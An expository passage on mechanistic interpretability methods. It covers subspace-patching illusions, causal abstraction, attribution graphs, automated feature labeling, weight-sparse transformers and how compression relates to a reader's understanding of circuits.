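Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that subspace patching can appear to find a concept in a part of the network that does not normally transmit it. Their simplest example has one input, three hidden neurons and one output:

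h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, y = 2h2 + h3

The output equals the input, and h3 alone seems to carry the value from one to the other. The neuron h1 is disconnected, because nothing depends on it, and h2 is dormant, because it is always 0 but would change the output if it weren't. Patching h3 from a run on 5 into a run on 1 raises the output from 1 to 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 also raises the output to 5, by changing the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The difference in h1 between the two runs determines the size of this change, which affects the output by moving h2 away from 0.

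Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. When the model completes "John gave a drink to", heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them but had seemed to contribute little. They searched its 3,072 neurons with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. Patching along the resulting direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 47 per cent, whereas patching the entire MLP increased it by 8 per cent.

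At least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer have no effect on anything later, because the MLP compresses its 3,072 numbers into 768. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, patching what remained cut the preference by only 13.5 per cent. A direction in the transformer's running total held up much better, with cuts of 141 per cent before the removal and 128 per cent after it. (A cut of more than 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

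Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of distributed alignment search, replied within two months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent things. They apply the removal test to h3 in the three-neuron network. Removing the part of h3 that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to reject the neuron that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

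This result depends on the direction's length. The procedure defined by Makelov and colleagues always uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. Rescaling the supposedly illusory direction has the same effect. The test rejects both directions before rescaling and accepts both after, so it can't tell them apart in this network. It may be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

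Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" are artificial in the three-neuron network, because rotating the hidden layer can put the illusory direction in the role of h3. Wu and colleagues likewise compare the network to the sum x − x + x, which has two different interpretations as a copy of x. Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the running total, and the architecture keeps the two separate.

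The two groups also disagree about whether there was much of an effect to explain. Patching along the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the direction in the running total. Wu and colleagues consider 4.2 per cent a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a cut of about 50 per cent without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that supplies half of the change needed is important even if it cannot flip the answer alone.

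Both sides agree on what the network outputs on any run, but they disagree about whether states such as (3, 2, 1), which no input produces, are evidence of how the network works on ordinary inputs. The patched direction can control the output. Whether it also stores the concept depends on what "stores" means. One reasonable definition requires the direction to affect the output in unpatched runs, and more runs could help determine whether it does.

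### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define when a network implements an algorithm. A researcher writes down the algorithm with named variables, maps the network's states to values of those variables, and requires interventions on the network to have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues present the theory as a common language for interpretability that can guard against "just-so" stories unconnected to what happens inside the model.

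Suppose a network sees four objects and should answer yes if both the first pair and the last pair match, or if neither does. A natural algorithm calculates L (whether the first pair matches) and then R (whether the last pair matches), and compares them. On (cat, cat, dog, cow), L is true and R is false, so the answer is no. On (pig, hen, fox, fox), L is false. Copying this value of L into the first run makes L and R both false, so the algorithm's answer becomes yes. To test the network, one patches whatever is supposed to store L from the second run into the first and checks whether the network's answer also becomes yes. Interchange intervention accuracy, on which 159 mappings of the XOR network scored perfectly, is based on swaps like this one.

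L may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses the layer's activations in new coordinates that give each variable its own coordinates. They overwrite the coordinates for L and then convert the activations back to the original coordinates. In the original version of distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map.

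Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. The theorem covers swaps of values that real inputs can produce, and it has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
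- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be grouped in an order that matches the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that a layer's activations determine the whole input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and by the third assumption some activation always makes the network give that answer. Roughly speaking, the map computes the algorithm, which the network is supposed to do. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding. They accept that the third can fail, although it seems to hold for language models in practice.

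The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, so they also tried to train one. On the matching task above, a flexible map was almost perfectly accurate in every layer of a small network. Linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer, which on its own might suggest that the equality variables were no longer there. Flexible maps also exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights. On the task of completing "Kristi gave it to" with the right name, they reached 100 per cent for untrained language models, which cannot do the task.

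Flexible maps did not always succeed. One algorithm, which copies the first object before working out the answer, stayed at around 50 per cent, apparently because the trained map was not powerful enough. More importantly, a map for the name task worked on new prompts but failed on prompts with names absent from its training. Testing on new names can therefore expose some maps that have only memorised the answers.

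The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as expected if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. But their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's performance, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

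Linearity does not rule out false matches either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but more flexible linear maps made such spurious pathways more likely. Even exact agreement does not show where in the network each variable is represented, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

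A rule about which maps to allow is part of the objective, like a penalty on circuit size. But the usual reason for the rule is the hypothesis that networks encode concepts linearly, which could be false. Sutter and colleagues note that this hypothesis is hard to test with a method that already assumes it. An empirical hypothesis doesn't fit neatly into the categories of search, choice of objective or compression.

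### Which assumptions access removes

In addition to their audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers in a larger audit has a section on identification assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, topic, venue and year, and could easily have missed a section in the main text. Only the smaller audit covered the main texts, but it had a single coder, and Lin and Liu chose its papers deliberately rather than at random. Six of those ten papers discussed some of their assumptions.

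The coders of the larger audit also often disagreed. They agreed 57 per cent of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26). Either 19 or 26 papers treat a validation score as a substitute for stating assumptions, depending on how one resolves the disagreements.

Lin and Liu's list of twelve assumptions is more useful than these counts. It covers activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing (training a simple classifier to read a concept from activations). In the table, "computable" means that, once the terms are defined, someone with full access to the network can answer the question for a given set of inputs by running it.

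| Assumption | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit completeness | The chosen components account for all causal pathways | Computable |
| Pathway exclusivity | Patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits | Computable |
| Feature completeness | The latents capture every feature that affects behaviour | Computable |
| Alignment faithfulness | Network and algorithm still correspond after interventions | Computable |
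| Causal locality | The concept lies in a few neurons or a small subspace | Computable |
| Metric sufficiency | The metric reflects the property of interest | Choice of objective |
| Behavioural sufficiency | The change in behaviour reflects the concept | Choice of objective |
| Feature atomicity | No latent divides into simpler ones | Choice of objective |
| Basis recoverability | The latents are the network's true features | Inference |
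| Monosemanticity | Each latent stands for one coherent concept | Inference |
| Optimisation validity | The search finds genuine alignments | Inference |
| Intervention completeness | Ablation removes all of the concept | Inference |

Researchers can measure feature completeness by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation and seeing how much worse the model gets. Leask and colleagues found that their smallest dictionary recovered 91.5 per cent of the performance the model lost when they set the layer to zero, and their largest recovered 98 per cent, so neither was complete. Wu and colleagues tested causal locality in GPT-2 small by looking for the signal about name order in the heads of layer 8. They found that the signal was spread across the heads, since no direction in any single head could change the model's answer and the two most important heads together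 did so less than 20 per cent of the time.

Some properties fall into more than one category. Pathway exclusivity is computable for whole components, but for directions inside a component it depends on the definitions that Makelov and Wu dispute. Feature atomicity is a choice when it concerns how finely to divide a description, but an experimenter can test the claim that later layers respond to "blue" in the same way whatever the shape by changing the colour and the shape separately.

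The last four assumptions remain inferences even with unlimited access. People judge whether a latent stands for one concept from a sample of the texts that activate it, and other texts might reveal a second meaning. A map that works on new names could still fail on new kinds of sentence. If a classifier can't find a concept after an ablation, a more powerful one might, because activations usually still differ between prompts after one direction out of hundreds is removed. Basis recoverability is the closest to classical causal discovery, because researchers must correctly infer hidden variables from indirect evidence. They can check a proposed edge of the computation graph against the code, but they have no such record of the network's true features, if any exist.

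## Reducing a circuit to something a person can read

A researcher may choose the variables and the objective, find a circuit that passes every test, and still be unable to read it. The 1,158-edge circuit for completing "John gave a drink to" works on every prompt, but a list of its edges shows only which components feed which others, not what any edge carries or why the model outputs the right name.

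In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. By that definition, a list of edges still needs to be translated. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the questions that remain once someone has found and verified a circuit: what role each node plays, whether the steps match an algorithm a person would recognise, and whether the circuit helps explain other outputs.

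### Dropping, grouping and naming

To turn a circuit into an explanation, a researcher usually drops the parts that matter least, groups the remaining parts that do similar work, and names what each group computes.

In the network that computes |x1 − x2|, dropping h2 gives the wrong output on (1, 4). Grouping h1 and h2 into one node with the value h1 + h2 loses nothing, because y depends only on their sum. The name "distance between the inputs" describes this node exactly, so one phrase can replace six edges. If a later node computed h1 − h2, the grouping would lose the sign of the difference.

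In a language model, each step normally loses something. Dropping parts loses some of the behaviour, and the researcher can measure how much by running what is left. Grouping loses the differences among a group's members, which is harmless only if nothing downstream depends on them. Naming loses whatever the words leave out, such as exactly which inputs activate a group and how strongly. To measure that loss, someone has to use the name to predict something.

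### How attribution graphs work

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, involve all three steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model released in 2024.

The method begins by replacing the MLPs, whose neurons are hard to read. Researchers train a transcoder much like a sparse autoencoder, but to approximate what an MLP computes from its input. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the running total at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

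a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_1→l a_1 + D_2→l a_2 + … + D_l→l a_l

Here x_l is the running total at layer l, a_l holds the values of that layer's features, E and D are learned weights, and ŷ_l approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

A version of an 18-layer research model that ran on these features alone chose the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with over 80 per cent confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two corrections for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features miss. If an MLP's true output is 5 and the features give 4.4, the error node adds 0.6. They also freeze the attention patterns, which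 determine how much each word draws on the others, and the divisors that the model uses to rescale its activations.

The repaired model is built to match the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features work the way the original does. Freezing is useful because it makes every feature's input a plain sum of its incoming edge weights. Each edge's weight is the source's value times a fixed number. For example, a feature with incoming edges of 3, 1.5 and −0.5 has an input of 4.

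Even for a short prompt the graph can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and so on. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

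People then group and name the remaining features. The research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of the features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merge the three into one "supernode" because only the word's first letter matters here. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues' simplified diagram shows "Dallas" leading to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku output "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside this two-step route.

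### How much of the computation survives

Error nodes have no inputs, so each path of influence traced backwards from the output ends at either a word of the prompt or an error node, where the explanation stops. The replacement score is the share of influence that ends at the prompt. The completeness score is more lenient and measures how much of each node's direct input comes from nodes other than error nodes, giving more weight to influential nodes.

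Completeness and replacement scores can differ widely. In a chain of five steps where errors supply 10 per cent of the input at each step, completeness is 0.9 but replacement is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), which presents a better way to choose which features are active, reports similar scores of 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement, averaged over 100 prompts. Transcoders that fix the number of active features separately for each layer scored 0.89 and 0.58 with the same total number. Even with the better method, 38 per cent of the influence traces back to errors that nobody can interpret.

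Pruning loses more. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give the completeness of the graph at four levels of pruning, with the pruned nodes counted as errors:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17, and then halving it lowers completeness by another 0.12. More completeness is lost per node removed as the graph gets small enough to take in at a glance.

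These scores apply to graphs with dozens or hundreds of nodes, but most readers see only the diagrams of supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, so the most readable version of the explanation has no faithfulness score. The diagrams sensibly leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features indicating that a prompt is about mathematics.

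Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained person can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours. Their most consistent finding was that the mechanisms are complex, and they suspect that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe them faithfully.

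Frozen attention accounts for some of the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

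### The graph of an imitation

An attribution graph belongs to a second network trained to imitate the model, so it is not a subgraph of the model's own computation graph. The first premise of the argument about circuit discovery therefore doesn't apply to it directly. For example, nobody can check whether "Texas" leads to "say Austin" by reading Haiku's code.

The cross-layer transcoder produces shorter graphs partly by departing from the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer give a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them all with features in the first layer. On another analogy prompt, it shortens the average path from 3.7 edges to 2.3. In the longer Copenhagen graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforce each other. The shorter graph lacks this interaction,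 so if the model really works that way, the shorter graph is easier to read because it is less accurate.

Researchers can test the imitation by intervening on the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the research model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. When they disturbed both networks in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. However, with attention frozen, the patching procedure almost guarantees that a direct edge will have its predicted effect, so only the indirect effects are a real test.

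Free interventions turn this identification problem into a long list of checks. Each check is exact for one prompt and one intervention, but there are too many to run them all, and a failed check may not show which part of the graph to correct.

### Letting language models do the grouping and naming

Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features and found none adequate. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the graphs to a model that also processes images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. Other researchers have automated the step with some success.

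The simplest approach uses fixed rules. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) names a feature "Texas" if it consistently peaks on that word, then groups features with the same name and the same type of role into a supernode.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, instead give a language model short descriptions of the features and ask it to sort them into groups. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it produced a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times, and amplifying that group made the right answer more likely. To compare these groups with human ones, they gave a language model only a group's description and asked it to pick out texts that activate the group. Human groups and automatic groups of similar size both scored 82 per cent, compared with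 50 for guessing.

Groups score well on this test if they have a clear topic, whether or not their members do the same job. In arithmetic, for example, Patel and colleagues found their labels too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had established. More generally, Shi and colleagues point out that a feature that is easy to describe in words is not necessarily one the network uses.

Arora and colleagues come closer to testing whether a circuit has been reduced to something a person can read. Their system, ADAG, works with ordinary MLP neurons and calculates two profiles for each: how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next word. It groups neurons with similar profiles. One language model then describes each group, and another predicts the profiles from the description alone. The score is the correlation between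 the predicted and actual values. On eight groups that people had chosen by hand, an expert's descriptions averaged 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs, while the language model's averaged 0.77 and 0.81. The language model had an advantage in this comparison, because ADAG generated 20 descriptions per group and kept the highest-scoring one.

A practical test gave mixed results. One prompt about leftover pills made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model give harmful medical advice in 28 per cent of its responses. Switching off 13 neurons that ADAG had labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88 per cent, as expected from the label, although a fifth of the responses became incoherent. But switching off a group labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered the harmful share to zero, and switching off one labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56 per cent. The groups clearly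 affect the behaviour, but these last two effects are the opposite of what a reader would expect, so someone who had only the labels would often have predicted the wrong direction.

Even careful human labels have this problem. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one pathway in Haiku that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Researchers can plot each addition feature over all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, but no such complete plot exists for a concept such as refusal. The addition plots revealed many mistakes in labels based on sample texts alone, such as labeling a feature for "6 plus 9" as "sums ending in 5".

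### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can also make a circuit easier to read by changing the network instead of the description. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can connect to only a few others.

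They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a set accuracy with everything else fixed at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well. These smaller circuits were also necessary, because removing them severely damaged performance.

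The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. Each part does something simple, so naming it requires little guesswork.

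A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but also makes the model less capable. Larger sparse models improve this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the best models.

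They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one, by training the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They call these results preliminary. Like a transcoder, a bridged model imitates the original model, so its mechanisms need to be checked against the original's.

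*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a July 2026 follow-up, examined whether single weights can be explained. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be, far more than in dense models. One weight can still take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

### Predicting failures from a circuit

The best evidence that these circuits are readable is a prediction. In another task, a model must close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. Gao and colleagues found that the model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the preceding text, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough.

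Averaging is a poor way to count, so if this account is right, unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make the model close two brackets on a flat list, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes only one. Both errors occurred in the full model, with nothing ablated. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Few circuits in the literature have passed a test like this, in which a short verbal account leads to an unexpected and correct prediction about inputs outside the original task.

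The people who made the predictions had also analysed the circuit, so the test doesn't show how much a reader would learn from the written account alone. Gao and colleagues chose their three worked examples because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. The account, whose diagram has seven nodes and four edges, also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections to the rest of the network.

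### Comparing explanations without writing them down

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, from March 2026, examines whether two models work the same way without first specifying how they work. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To estimate this, the paper's algorithm makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. It then compares internal activations, counting two networks as close if a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's. If two models work differently, each should always be closer to its own variant than to the other model, and the score is 0. If they work the same way, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, and the score is 1.

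The paper tested this with six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four were based on sorting and two on counting, and 100 transformers were built for each. Models with the same algorithm had high scores. Models with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting models. When completing "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

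One use would be to explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. On this task, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model counted as equivalent to one with 160 million parameters. But the method needs a circuit to start from, and similar activations are only indirect evidence of a similar algorithm. The method also cannot show whether a person could follow the shared explanation.

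The paper's definition of compression, which measures how different two implementations of the same explanation can be, is useful for thinking about readability. A complete copy of the network is an explanation with no compression, because only the network itself implements it. At the other extreme, "it computes this output from this input" is a single step that every network with the same behaviour implements. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, but neither helps anyone understand the network. A useful explanation is somewhere in between, and faithfulness alone cannot determine where.

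### Is a small circuit a readable one?

A circuit's size is a reasonable proxy for how easy it is to read when its parts are of the same kind and each is simple. Nine connections between neurons with clear roles are easier to follow than 150 between neurons without clear roles. For this reason, Gao and colleagues use the number of edges as their main measure, though they stress that it is "only a proxy" for interpretability.

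Circuit size fails as a proxy for readability when circuits are made of different kinds of parts. A circuit of three whole attention heads has fewer parts than one of 12 neurons, but each head contains thousands of weights and may do several unrelated jobs. At the extreme, the smallest circuit is the whole network treated as a single node. A tiny circuit can also be misleading, like the three-edge one that seems to count names.

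Counting bits instead of edges does not solve this. There are about 2⁶⁹⁹ ways to choose 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, so 699 bits, or less than 90 bytes, are enough to record the circuit that ACDC found for "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The circuit with 1,158 edges takes about 7,200 bits, still less than a page of text. Both records are short only because they leave out what the edges do. A shorter record can also be harder to read, as a compressed file is.

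In one of Gao and colleagues' results, the two measures move in opposite directions. They note that recording which weights are nonzero takes more bits in a larger model, even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same. Yet the larger model had smaller circuits for their tasks. A description's length can track readability only if the description uses terms the reader already knows and the length includes explanations of any new ones.

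Dictionaries of features have a similar trade-off. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew. As with sparse autoencoders, a larger dictionary splits an idea into more features, so someone has to group them back together.

### Compression and the objective

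Most searches already penalise circuit size, so dropping parts is built into the objective. Grouping parts can be added to the objective too, once the researcher defines similarity and sets the number of groups. ADAG calculates the similarities, but the number of groups is still chosen by hand.

Naming can also be scored by how well a reader who has only the explanation predicts what the network will do on new inputs or after new interventions. In principle, one could add this score to the objective, and compression would then consist of choosing an objective and searching for the explanation that does best on it for its length.

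This would differ from ordinary circuit search because the candidates would be texts, which are far more varied than subgraphs, and the score would depend on the reader. A language model might predict well from a list of 200 features that no person could keep in mind, and an expert might predict well from a phrase that means nothing to a beginner. Complete access to the network lets us check a reader's predictions, but we still need a reader to make them. It therefore makes sense to keep compression as a separate item on the argument's list, even though it could be written as one more term.

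The right amount of detail also depends on the reader's purpose. Knowing that the bracket model takes an average is enough to predict that it will fail on long lists. Someone who wants to repair the fault also needs to know that channel 1249 stores the average.
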